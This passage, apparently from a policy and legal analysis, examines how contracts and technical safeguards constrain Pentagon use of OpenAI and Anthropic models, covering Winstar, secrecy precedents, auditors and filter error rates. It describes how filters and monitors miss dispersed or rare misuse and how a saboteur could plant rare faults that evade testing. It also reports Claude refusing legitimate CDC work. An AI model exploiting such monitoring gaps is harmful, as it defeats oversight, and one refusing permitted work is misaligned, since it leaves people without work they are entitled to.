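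Many ordinary contracts also let an agency change specifications or deliveries without the supplier's consent, in return for a fair adjustment to the price, schedule or both. The usual terms for commercial products instead require both sides to agree. In an other transaction agreement, the supplier has to negotiate any right to compensation for such changes. Bell, a procurement lawyer, warns that agencies' templates often favour the government more than the ordinary clauses do, although much of the language is negotiable.

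A change order usually concerns what the supplier delivers, so using one to delete a limit on the agency's use of the product would be a stretch. But the parties to an other transaction agreement could give the agency that power. Google's agreement reportedly goes partway by requiring the company to adjust its safety filters on request.

A 2016 Government Accountability Office study, cited in an ACC (2025) training session for company lawyers, found that agencies made limited use of these agreements, mostly for research and development. But from 2019 through 2021, they accounted for more than $37 billion of defence spending.

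An agency that terminates a contract to escape a limit on the model also loses the model. A change in the law is more useful to such an agency, because it may remove the limit while letting the agency keep the model.

### OpenAI's claim that its contract freezes the law

OpenAI says its agreement prevents this by referring to the law as it stood at signing. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security partnerships, defended the claim on X. When another user asked whether the Pentagon took "applicable law" to mean the law at signing or the law at the time of use, she replied that "we intended it to mean" the law at signing, which did not answer the question about the Pentagon.

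*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld 2026) reproduces this exchange and argues that OpenAI is mistaken. The argument is convincing as far as the published wording goes. The phrase "applicable law" has no date. The limit on autonomous weapons covers cases where law or policy "requires human control", so it narrows if that requirement is relaxed. The contract does cite the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but the year is part of the act's name. Congress has amended the act many times, and nobody thinks the Pentagon promised to follow the 1978 text.

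Only the directive on autonomous weapons has a version date, and Howard and Versweyveld read the sentence containing that date as a description of the directive, not a promise to keep following it. Tillipman, in Washington Technology, thinks the date offers limited support for OpenAI's reading, but that tying the contract to that version would depend on language OpenAI has not published, such as a reference to the directive "as in effect on" a particular day.

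Howard and Versweyveld also argue that American law would defeat a freeze whatever the parties intended, but their precedents for this are weaker. In 1871 a railway gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the couple could not enforce the agreement. In an older case, a company with a state charter to run lotteries could not stop Mississippi from banning lotteries a year later.

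The Mottleys and the lottery company both wanted something that had become illegal. Even if the use OpenAI wants to prevent becomes legal, the Pentagon can still refrain from it without breaking any law. The precedents would help the Pentagon only if Congress required it to use OpenAI's system in a way the contract forbids.

### What the Supreme Court decided in Winstar

Howard and Versweyveld rely most on a case about savings banks, or thrifts. About 435 American thrifts failed between 1981 and 1983, and the federal insurer could not afford to pay off all their depositors. Regulators therefore persuaded healthier companies to take over failing thrifts. In return, if a thrift owed more than it owned, its buyer could count the difference as an asset, called supervisory goodwill.

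One buyer, Glendale, took over a thrift whose debts exceeded its assets by more than $734 million. Without the promise about goodwill, the takeover would have immediately made Glendale insolvent by about $460 million. In 1989 Congress passed a law that phased out this use of goodwill. Regulators seized two of the three thrifts in the case, and all three companies sued.

According to Howard and Versweyveld, the Supreme Court held that a clause about "applicable" statutes did not freeze the law. *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) discusses such a clause, but the clause bound a thrift, not the government. Justice David Souter wrote that the thrift had to obey the new law but could still argue that the law had put the government in breach.

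The contracts also incorporated letters and resolutions from the time of each takeover, which set out how the thrift could count its goodwill. The government said these documents only described its policy at the time, much as Howard and Versweyveld say about the sentence on the Pentagon's directive. Souter called the government's reading "fundamentally implausible". The contracts expressly made the documents part of the agreement, and it would have been "madness" for a company to take over an insolvent thrift if regulators could withdraw the favourable treatment whenever they liked.

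The Court ruled seven to two for the thrifts. In Souter's view, which four of the seven shared, the government had in effect sold them insurance. Congress could still change the rules, but the government had to cover any resulting losses.

OpenAI could use the case to argue that an agency can make a binding promise tied to the rules in force on a particular date. It would have a harder time showing that the Pentagon made one. The thrifts had documents that were plainly part of their contracts, and no sensible company would have signed without the promise. OpenAI has published no comparable clause, and seven weeks before the deal Hegseth had ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which makes it less likely that the Pentagon meant to accept a narrower term.

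### Two defences only a government has

The government argued in Winstar that a promise to give up a sovereign power binds it only if the promise is unmistakable. Souter replied that this doctrine applies only when a promise limits a sovereign power, as a promise not to tax someone does. A contract to buy food for the army limits no such power, and he thought nobody would seriously apply the doctrine to "humdrum supply contracts".

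Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for three of the seven, thought the doctrine did apply but treated it as a presumption about what the parties meant. Governments do not usually agree to curtail their powers, so a court should not assume that they have. Howard and Versweyveld quote this passage as a sign that freezing clauses are presumptively invalid. But Scalia used the presumption to interpret contracts, not to strike down clauses, and he voted for the thrifts.

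The other defence is the sovereign acts doctrine, under which the government does not breach its contracts by passing laws or taking measures that are "public and general". In the leading case, Horowitz bought silk from the army's Ordnance Department. The government's railway administration then placed an embargo on silk freight, and the price fell before his silk arrived. He got no damages, because the embargo applied to everyone and a private seller in the same position would have had an excuse.

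Souter's opinion limits the defence in two ways. An act is not general if a substantial part of its effect is to release the government from its own contracts, though only three justices joined that part. Even a general act excuses the government only where it would excuse a private party, for instance when performance has become impossible and the contract did not put that risk on the party asking to be excused. Chief Justice William Rehnquist complained in dissent that this reduced the doctrine to a "shell", according to the Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar*. The doctrine survived, and Howard and Versweyveld cite a 2008 appeals court decision that it is "inherent in every government contract".

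Suppose the Pentagon had clearly promised OpenAI to follow the 2023 directive, and then issued a looser one. The new directive might well be public and general, but the Pentagon could still follow the old one when using OpenAI's model, so it would have no excuse for breaking its promise. It would have a better defence if a general statute ordered the military to automate a decision that the old directive reserved for people.

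### A licence with a date in it

A hire company might rent out a van on condition that nobody drives it above 70 miles an hour, the legal limit when the contract is signed. If the legislature later raises the limit to 80, the customer still has to keep the van to 70. The contract hasn't stopped the legislature from changing the law, since the customer can drive any other van at 80.

An AI developer could do the same by licensing only uses that were lawful on a given date. If Congress later authorised a new kind of surveillance, the agency could still carry it out with its own software or another supplier's. The licence restricts only what the developer sells, so it is much closer to a contract for the army's food than to a tax exemption.

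Howard and Versweyveld object that a freeze would constrain Congress in practice, because the Pentagon would be unlikely to support a law that contradicted its own contract. Responding to a similar worry in Winstar, Souter accepted that liability might deter some regulation by making it more expensive, but he did not think this surrendered the power to regulate. The objection would be more serious if every capable supplier froze the same law for ten years, since any new authority Congress granted might then be of little use. Congress could still fund the government's own model.

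The distinction therefore seems sound, but OpenAI's published wording does not use it. The wording begins by licensing "all lawful purposes", with no date. A clause that applied the distinction would license only uses permitted by the statutes, directives and official interpretations in effect on, say, 27 February 2026, and would add that no later change extends the licence. Including interpretations would create a problem, because some of the government's legal opinions on surveillance are secret and the developer might be freezing a text it had never seen.

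Investment contracts offer a model for such wording. A company about to build a mine or pipeline abroad may ask the host state for a stabilization (or freezing) clause, under which only the laws in force at signing govern the project. Howard and Versweyveld argue that nobody would need these clauses if contracts froze the law automatically. The experts they consulted could not recall one in US government procurement.

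Unlike the AI developer, the foreign investor worries that taxes or environmental rules will become stricter, so the clause exempts the project from later laws or requires the state to compensate the investor for their effects. This constrains the legislature, whereas a developer with a dated licence asks for no exemption. But investors can often take complaints to an international tribunal, and they can usually calculate how much a new tax has cost them. A developer with a classified contract is unlikely to be able to do either.

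### Money after the event

Even if OpenAI proved that the Pentagon had broken a frozen limit, it would probably win only money. The thrifts in Winstar did not ask a court to exempt them from the new law, and two of them no longer existed as independent businesses. Two years after the ruling, the Department of Justice was still determining which government fund should pay (*Appropriate Source for Payment of Judgments and Settlements*, 1998).

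Under the ordinary rules, a supplier must keep working during a dispute, which protects the mission, as Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) explains. This is sensible when the dispute is about the price of a spare part. But if a developer objects to a surveillance programme, it could have to keep supplying the model for two years while it waits for a ruling. An "other transaction" agreement could let the developer suspend the disputed use immediately, but only if the agency agreed to that in advance.

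The size of the award is also a problem, because contract damages generally compensate the supplier only for its own loss. In the earlier surveillance example, a developer that wins in full recovers its loss of 30. The agency is still 70 ahead, and the people under surveillance, who lost 200, get nothing. If the developer has only a one in ten chance of proving its case, the agency can expect to pay 3.

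The parties could agree on a larger sum in advance, but American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that works as a penalty rather than a fair estimate of the loss. A sum that included harm to outsiders would be hard to defend as such an estimate.

OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach is termination, but Tillipman points out that the conduct would already have happened by then. To stop one programme, a developer would also have to end the whole contract, including uses nobody objects to, such as translation and logistics. OpenAI has not published a notice period or said whether the Pentagon would get time to fix a breach. The government might not accept the withdrawal either, since Hegseth had already threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

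### When a court cannot hear the evidence

In July 1861 President Abraham Lincoln hired William Lloyd to spy on the Confederacy for $200 a month. Lloyd stayed behind enemy lines for the whole Civil War, but afterward the government paid only his expenses. His estate sued for the salary, roughly $9,000.

In *Totten, Administrator, v. United States*, from its October 1875 term, the Supreme Court accepted that Lincoln had the authority to make the contract with Lloyd. The contract was valid, but Lloyd's estate could not enforce it. The Court reasoned that both sides must have understood that they could never speak about the arrangement, and that a lawsuit would itself have broken that condition.

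Both sides announce the Pentagon's AI contracts, so the contracts are not secret in that sense, and General Dynamics is a closer comparison. In 1988 the navy hired two companies to develop a stealth aircraft, the A-12, for a fixed price of $4.8 billion. By the end of 1990 they were almost two years behind schedule, and in January 1991 the navy terminated the contract for default, meaning it blamed the companies. It demanded $1.35 billion back. The companies replied that the government had withheld what it already knew about building stealth aircraft.

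The government gave ten members of the contractors' legal team access to secret material about two earlier stealth aircraft, and four of the ten saw the most sensitive parts. Secrets still leaked. At a deposition in March 1993, a former Navy official revealed secrets that neither side's lawyers had clearance to hear, and copies of the testimony circulated for a month before security officials noticed. After a second leak, the Air Force warned that even innocuous questions were dangerous, and the trial court stopped that line of inquiry.

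In 2011, twenty years after the termination, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that if secrets prevent a court from judging a plausible defence, the court should leave the parties where they stood on the day they filed suit. Each side then keeps whatever money and property it has. The companies kept the $1.35 billion that the government wanted back, but did not get the $1.2 billion that a lower court had once awarded them.

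The Court thought this produced "very rough" equity between two parties who both wanted money. The result would be much more one-sided in a dispute over an AI limit, because an agency already running the forbidden programme would keep the model and whatever it had learned, while the developer would keep only fees it would have earned anyway.

General Dynamics is a narrow precedent. The Court called the remedy a last resort for cases in which both sides have enough evidence for a trial but too much remains secret for a reliable judgment. A developer that complains of misuse may not have enough evidence to qualify. Its case would look more like one from 1953, in which the widows of three civilians killed on a test flight of a B-29 bomber asked for the accident report. The government kept the report secret, and the Court let the case go on without it. A developer whose proof consists of classified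 logs would likewise have to proceed without them, and would lack evidence for its claim.

A court could settle some disputes without secret information about operations. For example, a judge could decide whether "applicable law" means the law at signing by reading the contract alone. The developer would still need a real dispute to bring, and it might not know that it had one. But a public ruling on the wording would at least bind the agency's lawyers when they next advised on a programme.

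The Court also observed that contractors can plan for secrecy, for example by negotiating when the government has to make progress payments. By the same logic, a developer should plan for the possibility that the courts will not hear a dispute. It would be in a far better position if it hosted the model itself and had a contractual right to suspend a disputed use than if it had handed over a copy.

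### Who could check instead

If an agency used purchased data to run Brad Carson's search for visitors to a Tulsa mosque every morning, someone trying to catch this would have to see that the searches form a series, that the data came from a broker, and that the people in it are American.

OpenAI's own staff might see the series of requests. The company says its arrangement allows it to "independently verify" compliance and that security-cleared engineers and researchers will be involved. But a security clearance does not entitle anyone to know everything about an operation. The requests might not show where the agency got the records or why it wanted them, and an employee who did find out could not freely tell the public or even uncleared colleagues. The company also has a commercial reason not to scrutinize a large customer too closely.

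The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, could in principle see much more. Inspectors general have a statutory right to their department's records, so the Pentagon's could compare the searches with the purchase of the data and the legal advice behind the programme. But the defence secretary can block an inquiry that touches on intelligence or operational plans, as long as Congress gets an explanation. The president can also dismiss an inspector general, as Trump did with the Pentagon's in January 2025. An inspector general works for the government and has no duty to the developer, which may never learn of a breach if the report is classified.

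The contract could instead appoint an outside auditor with the necessary clearances, who would read a random sample of requests and report only whether they kept to the limits. If an agency made 10,000 requests in a month and 50 broke a limit, a sample of 200 would have nearly a two in three chance of including at least one of them. If only five did, the chance would fall to about one in ten, so sampling guards better against routine misuse than against rare, serious abuse. Sampling also depends on complete logs, because the auditor would not see the mosque search if the agency ran it on a separate system.

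An auditor can report a breach but cannot settle a dispute about what counts as one. The parties could agree on an adjudicator for such disputes, perhaps a retired judge with a clearance, who would hear both sides in a secure room and decide within days. This would avoid the publicity that defeated Lloyd's estate. It would also meet part of the Pentagon's objection to a supplier's veto, because neither the supplier nor the agency would make the final decision. But the adjudicator would see only the evidence the two sides produced, so a developer that cannot see the agency's work would need the auditor's findings to bring a case.

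Other transaction agreements can provide for an auditor and an adjudicator, but OpenAI's published clauses mention neither. The agency would have to let more people read its secrets, and the A-12 litigation gives it a respectable reason to refuse. Even if it agreed, the developer should not count on a court to enforce a classified decision against the government. It would be safer for the contract to state that a finding of breach automatically releases the developer from its duty to supply the model for that use.

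## Technical safeguards

A technical safeguard may stop a forbidden use before it begins, without the developer having to prove anything, whereas an auditor or adjudicator can deal with the use only after it has begun. How well a safeguard works depends on who controls it and what information it receives.

### What each safeguard can detect

Developers train some limits into the model itself, so that it declines certain requests wherever it runs, even on a classified network the developer cannot reach. The model can base a refusal only on the request, the earlier conversation and whatever documents or tools the agency has connected. If each session starts afresh, it cannot connect today's search for visitors to a Tulsa mosque with yesterday's.

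Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check the text going into or coming out of the main model. An input filter can reject a request before it reaches the main model. An output filter can catch a harmful answer to a harmless-looking question, such as a request to summarise a spreadsheet that turns out to contain files on journalists. Whoever runs a filter can update it without retraining the main model. But a filter that checks one exchange at a time will miss a pattern spread over many exchanges.

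Monitoring software records requests for later review and may score them for risk. Because it can compare thousands of requests, it has the best chance of revealing that the Tulsa searches form a series. It does not prevent the first few searches, and it is useful only if someone with the power to act reads the results.

Cloud-only hosting keeps the model on the host's servers, so the agency has no copy to move elsewhere, and the host can change the filters or cut off access. Hosting does not itself examine requests.

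Cleared staff, unlike software, can ask an officer what a task is for, but there are never many of them. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request can check 240 in an eight-hour day, or 4,800 in a month of 20 working days. Checking a million requests a month would take more than 200 reviewers, so in practice staff can review only a sample or the requests that software flags.

### Acting before the harm

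In the earlier surveillance example, the programme was worth 100 to the agency and did 200 of harm to the people under surveillance, and the damages a developer could expect were too small to deter anyone. Suppose instead that a filter stops 95 per cent of the programme's requests and reduces the benefit and the harm in proportion. The agency then gains 5 and the people under surveillance lose 10. The programme may no longer be worth the effort of running, and nobody has had to discover it, value the harm or reveal a secret in court.

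A filter can run inside a classified network without sending anything out, so the agency does not have to reveal its work to the supplier. Tillipman thinks that technical enforcement may be able to stop misuse as it happens, which contract terms cannot do, and that OpenAI's safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in its agreement.

Delay favours the agency in a lawsuit, but when a filter blocks the programme, the agency has to wait. That is welcome if the filter is right, but a filter can stop an urgent and legitimate task just as quickly.

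### Claude Gov and OpenAI's safety stack

Anthropic and OpenAI describe almost opposite arrangements. The account of Claude Gov below comes from Judge Lin's August 2026 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California), and the account of the other deployment comes from OpenAI.

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's Pentagon deployment |
|---|---|---|
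| Where it runs | On Pentagon systems and partners' platforms, after Anthropic has handed it over | In the cloud only |
| Changes to the model | Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a deployed copy | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack |
| Filters | A monitor scores prompts for risk but cannot block them | OpenAI runs and updates classifiers |
| What the developer can check | Neither the prompts nor the risk scores | OpenAI says it can independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines |
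| Limits on use | Purely contractual | Contractual and technical |

The commercial version of Claude has more protection than Claude Gov. The commercial safeguards work in real time to detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and they sometimes intervene. Anthropic said in its appeal brief that it can influence the model's behaviour for the Pentagon only before deployment, so training is the one technical means it has of restraining the Pentagon.

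In early March 2026, thezvi described stronger safeguards on Claude Gov than the court later did, writing that external classifiers could refuse requests and that Anthropic engineers working alongside the customer could monitor queries. The court's account is more reliable because it rests on a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, which the government did not rebut and partly relied on itself. Thezvi used both public and private sources, and may have been told about the commercial safeguards or about help that engineers gave during setup.

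Both companies had reasons to describe their arrangements as they did. The Pentagon had called Anthropic dangerous because of its supposed access to Claude, so Anthropic benefited from showing in court that it had none. OpenAI was answering critics who thought it had given in, so it benefited from stressing how much control it kept. But Anthropic's opponent in court ran the systems and could have contradicted a false account, while nobody in a comparable position has tested OpenAI's account. For example, OpenAI says that its staff are "in the loop", but it doesn't say whether an engineer can stop a request or only advise on it.

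### Ten prohibited requests in a million

Even a filter that the developer fully controls will make mistakes, and these are hard to manage when misuse is rare. Suppose an agency sends a million requests in a month, 10 of which are prohibited, and the filter catches 95 per cent of prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others. On average, it will catch 9.5 of the 10 prohibited requests and wrongly flag about 5,000 others, so only about one flag in 530 will be correct.

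If the filter blocks everything it flags, it interrupts 5,000 legitimate tasks to stop 9 or 10 forbidden ones. If it sends them to a person for review, one reviewer spending two minutes on each could just about finish them in a month. But the reviewer would need to be very accurate, because they would see hundreds of legitimate requests for every forbidden one. If they wrongly upheld 1 per cent of the false alarms, 50 of the roughly 60 confirmed violations would be mistakes.

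Published error rates are lower than the one in this example. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that its filters raised the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported that a newer system refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. With that rate and the same 95 per cent catch rate, the agency's million requests would produce about 500 false alarms, and roughly one flag in 54 would be correct.

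Those filters mainly target help with weapons such as chemical and biological ones, where the content of a question reveals a good deal about whether it is dangerous. The figures may not apply to surveillance, where a question's content often reveals much less. OpenAI's statement about its Pentagon deployment gives no error rates.

The same filter does much better against a large programme. If 10,000 of the million requests are prohibited, it catches 9,500 and raises about 4,950 false alarms, so nearly two flags in three are correct. A sudden rise in flags would also be a warning. These figures assume that the filter's mistakes are independent, which is optimistic. If it fails to recognise one search of purchased location data as surveillance, it will probably miss the next thousand for the same reason.

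### Identical requests with different purposes

Suppose an analyst asks a model to list every phone that was near a certain building on 2 March, and the other places each phone went that week. The analyst might have a court's permission to search for a bomber. The analyst might instead be checking whether soldiers' phones reveal the position of an army base. Or there might have been a protest outside the building, and someone wants to know who came. The request could be worded identically in all three cases.

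The requests differ in who is asking, under what authority, where the data came from, whether the phones' owners are American, and what will happen to the list. Very little of this information is in the text, so a better classifier would not solve the problem. Asking the analyst would not settle it either, because the model cannot check the answer.

Weapons raise the same difficulty. A model that ranks vehicles in drone footage by military importance may be helping with an exercise, a review of last week's mission or a live strike. In a live strike, an officer may or may not look at the ranking before a weapon fires. Any such check happens in the agency's own software, after the model has answered.

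The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, ran into a version of this problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial model of Claude refused some of its prompts. A question about how a dangerous pathogen spreads, for example, reads much the same from a CDC scientist as from someone planning an attack. When Anthropic learned of the refusals, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work. Government lawyers repeatedly cited the incident in the California case, but Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even negligent, or was unhappy with the solution.

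The incident strongly suggests that a supplier's safeguards can obstruct legitimate government work, but it is poor evidence of sabotage. Anthropic developed Claude Gov partly to avoid such obstruction. It explains in its brief that standard versions of Claude may refuse to work with classified material, and that it trained Claude Gov to handle this material better. The training made the model more useful to the agencies, but it also meant that Anthropic had to rely more on them to use it properly.

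The contract could require the agency to supply some of the missing context by labelling every request with its legal authority, the source of the data and whether the data concerns Americans. A filter could then reject any request labelled as using commercial data about Americans, which is a far easier test than recognising "mass surveillance". An analyst could still enter a false label, but the log would then contain a specific false statement that an inspector general or outside auditor could check against the purchase records. Labelling would also take time, and the labels would reveal something about operations to anyone who could read them, so the developer's staff might not be allowed to see them.

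### If the filter blocks a lawful use

A supplier that accepts an all-lawful-uses clause and also runs its own filters has made two promises that can conflict. Tillipman asks which takes precedence if OpenAI's safety stack blocks a use that the clause would permit.

Many such cases will be errors that both sides want fixed, as when a filter mistakes a logistics request for targeting. The hard case is when the filter works as OpenAI intended but the Pentagon insists that the use is lawful.

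OpenAI could argue that its contract only gives permission. The contract says that the Pentagon "may use" the system for all lawful purposes, but does not promise that the system will carry out every lawful task. The Pentagon could reply that a task the system is unable to do is different from one OpenAI has deliberately blocked, and that a supplier that deliberately blocks what the contract allows has taken back part of what it sold.

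The second reading appears to have worried people during the talks with Anthropic. According to thezvi, both sides cared so much about the wording because they believed an all-lawful-uses clause would make it illegal to build a safety stack that intentionally refused lawful and otherwise safe requests. Thezvi does not vouch for that view. If it is correct, a developer that accepted the clause would give up technical limits as well as contractual ones, which is much more than the wording suggests.

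Hegseth's January memorandum requires "any lawful use" language and also tells the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical guardrails and refusals too. A more explicit draft clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, would forbid AI systems to refuse to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Hegseth's memorandum is addressed to officials and does not change OpenAI's contract, but it shows how the Pentagon would probably want to read it.

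OpenAI has a stronger contractual basis for filtering surveillance than for filtering weapons uses. Its March amendment prohibits intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, so a filter that blocks such surveillance enforces the contract. As thezvi notes, the amendment gives OpenAI a basis for building safeguards around its own interpretation of those words, and this may restrain the Pentagon more than the words alone would. The published sentence on autonomous weapons applies only where law or policy already requires human control. A filter that went further would have no published prohibition behind it, only OpenAI's claim to full discretion over the safety stack. A specific prohibition therefore helps a developer justify a filter, even if the developer doesn't expect a court to enforce the prohibition.

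Tillipman quotes Sam Altman telling employees that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also told them that they did not get to make operational decisions. On that account, the Pentagon accepts the filters because it wants the model, and it would have less reason to accept them if a rival offered an equally good model without them.

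The parties could avoid the conflict by listing the safeguards in the contract and stating that they apply even when they block a lawful use. They would also need a quick way to correct false alarms, perhaps by letting a blocked request through once an agency official and a security-cleared engineer both agree. Google reportedly accepted the opposite arrangement, under which it must adjust its filters on request.

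### Does cloud hosting rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI says that its cloud deployment could not power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model on board. This is right for some weapons. A drone that has to find its own targets after an enemy has jammed its radio link cannot reach a server, so it must carry everything it needs.

Many drones stay connected for most of a flight. Suppose a drone sends an image to a large model in the cloud, which picks out a lorry as the target and replies within 2.5 seconds. A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour would move about 42 metres in that time, but a simple tracking program on the drone could keep the camera on it and guide the attack. The large model would have chosen the target from hundreds of miles away, possibly without any person's approval. A delay of several minutes would hardly matter if the target were a building.

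A weapon is fully autonomous, in Amodei's sense, if nobody takes part in choosing and attacking the target, regardless of where the computer is. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought OpenAI's restriction made no difference because any such use would run in the cloud anyway. That goes too far, given the case of the jammed drone, but it is closer to the truth for a model that needs a data centre to run. A model can also contribute to targeting without being inside a weapon. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets in Iran through Palantir's Maven system.

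Cloud hosting may still help indirectly. A steady stream of drone images with requests for a target would look unusual, and a host that noticed it could ask questions or suspend the service. This depends on whether the host monitors use and whether its staff can access the classified system. OpenAI's broader answer, that its safety stack, contract and personnel together prevent autonomous weapons, is therefore more plausible than its claim about the cloud alone.

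Hosting matters even less for surveillance, because an agency would normally analyse large databases on servers anyway. When OpenAI explains why the Pentagon could not use its models for mass surveillance, it cites the safety stack, the contract, existing law and its personnel, but not cloud hosting.

### A supplier that can change the model

The more control a developer keeps, the more an agency has to trust it. Emil Michael wrote in his memorandum of March 2026 that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of hidden biases, backdoors and "drift", meaning that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

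A military customer has reason to worry that a supplier could withdraw or change a model. Losing a translation tool during a trade dispute would be inconvenient, but if the supplier withdrew a system that was tracking incoming missiles, people may die. The supplier's motives hardly matter, since a well-meant update that made the model more cautious could do the same damage as sabotage.

But the memorandum was mostly wrong about Claude Gov. Judge Lin found that a deployed model cannot degrade or change on its own. Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. The government's record contained no explanation of how Anthropic could technically have disabled Claude during an operation. By the summer, the government had largely dropped the claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It relied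 instead on its distrust of the company.

Michael's worry fits OpenAI's account of its own deployment better. A company that runs and updates classifiers could change them and block something that had worked before. Tillipman's view that OpenAI's structure removed this risk for the Pentagon is hard to reconcile with the company's claim to full control of its safeguards. Unpublished terms might limit when OpenAI can change the safeguards, or the Pentagon might trust the company not to use that power.

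A contract could reduce the risk without removing the filters. It might require OpenAI to give notice of each update, let the Pentagon test it first and keep the old version available during an operation. These terms would slow repairs. If OpenAI discovered that a filter was failing to catch a whole class of forbidden searches, those searches would continue until the Pentagon had approved the replacement.

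Keeping a deployed model static does not resolve concerns about the next version. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that it hardly mattered whether one considered the current model or the one the Pentagon would need in three months, since AI would by then be "totally different from the AI of today" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Katsas later wrote the majority opinion, which held that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

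Anthropic responds by pointing to the testing that each new model must pass. The Pentagon and the cloud providers give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its responses with model baselines and human responses. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon decides when to deploy a new version, and that it never explained in its record why this testing would be inadequate.

Tests of this kind are good at finding common faults but poor at finding rare ones. If testers try 10,000 prompts on a new version that fails at one task in 100, they will see about 100 failures. If it fails only in circumstances that arise once in 100,000 prompts, they have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a failure. A saboteur would choose a rare fault, and training could also produce one by accident. At the same hearing, according to Bloomberg Government, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable".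 That concern applies to every supplier's models, including those the Pentagon was buying to replace Claude.

Supplying a new version is also the only way Anthropic can tighten the limits it trains into Claude Gov. The Pentagon can reject a version that refuses too much and keep the one it has already tested. That model remains reliable but falls further behind newer models each month, and the Pentagon still needs a developer to supply the next one.

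## Hold-up and renegotiation

Once a developer has built a model for one agency, and the agency has organised its work around that model, both will find it expensive to leave. Either side may then use the other's relationship-specific investment to extract a better deal, a problem economists call hold-up.

### After the money is spent

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, use a printing press to illustrate hold-up. A printer installs a press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. The only other interested publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can plead that business is bad and cut its payment to just over $3,500. The printer still does better by accepting than by switching, so it accepts and loses almost $2,000 a day.

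The printer may have had many possible customers before it installed the press. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Oliver Williamson used the term "fundamental transformation" for this change from many potential partners to one. In *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (1988), Benjamin Klein described the 1978 paper as being about the "hold-up" potential that such investments create.

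Suppose a developer spends 60 on a classified version of its model that nobody else can buy. The agency has agreed to pay 100, and running the model will cost 20, so the developer expects a profit of 20. Once it has spent the 60, it can't get the money back by leaving. If it continues, it will receive 100 and spend another 20, so it is better off accepting any new terms that cost it less than 80 than leaving.

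| Cost of the new terms to the developer | Gain from continuing | Result for the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | Profit of 20 |
| 20 | 60 | Breaks even |
| 50 | 30 | Loss of 30 |
| 80 | 0 | Loss of 60 |
| 90 | −10, so it stops | Loss of 60 |

The new terms could lower the price or remove a prohibition. If they removed a prohibition, the developer might lose 50 through resignations and departing customers. It would still accept, but the deal would leave it worse off than if it had never started.

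A second buyer would help the developer refuse costly changes. If an allied government would pay 70 for the same version, the developer could earn 50 after running costs by selling there instead, so it would refuse any change that cost it more than 30.

Hold-up can also prevent useful projects. If the model is worth 130 to the agency, the project produces a total gain of 50 (130 − 60 − 20). But suppose the developer expects the agency to reopen the deal after the developer has spent the 60, and expects the two to split the remaining gain of 110 (130 − 20) equally. The developer would get 55, which does not cover the 60, so it would not build the model.

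The printer can hold up the publisher too. A newspaper that cannot print tomorrow's edition suffers immediately, so a threat to remove the press is credible even if carrying it out would be illegal. In the AI example, the agency gains 30 from the contract as agreed. If losing the model suddenly would also cause it 90 in losses from disrupted work, it would accept new terms that left it up to 120 worse off. A developer could use this vulnerability to raise its price or add restrictions.

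### What each side had at stake

Anthropic had invested in Claude Gov and its 18-month clearance, and in June 2025 it obtained the government's highest cloud security certifications for unclassified work. Some of these investments also had value outside the Pentagon. Intelligence agencies used Claude, and in August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. But other agencies are alternative customers only if they can decide for themselves what to buy, and on 27 February Trump ordered all of them to stop using Claude.

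Anthropic could still afford to lose the Pentagon's business. The award was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the company told the California court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue alone. Most of what it had spent developing Claude also served its commercial customers.

*Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified networks. It cites Michael's statements on the All-In podcast that Claude had become "deeply embedded" in the department and that other AI companies had been less aggressive in sending engineers to work with customers. The six months Hegseth allowed for a replacement are further evidence of this dependence, and even that was too short. In September, Vincent reported that the department expected to finish moving its classified work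 by October.

### From September 2025 to March 2026

The Pentagon "did not object" to the two limits when it began using Claude Gov, according to Anthropic, and did not insist on all lawful uses until September 2025, during the talks about GenAI.mil. Fortune (2026) describes Michael and his colleagues as renegotiating existing terms.

Weeks of silence followed the first emails in December. In January, Michael wrote that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV", according to The Next Web. On 15 January Amodei sent a detailed explanation of the limits Anthropic wanted. He said they came from the company's knowledge of how the models fail, not from second-guessing the department's operations. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles".

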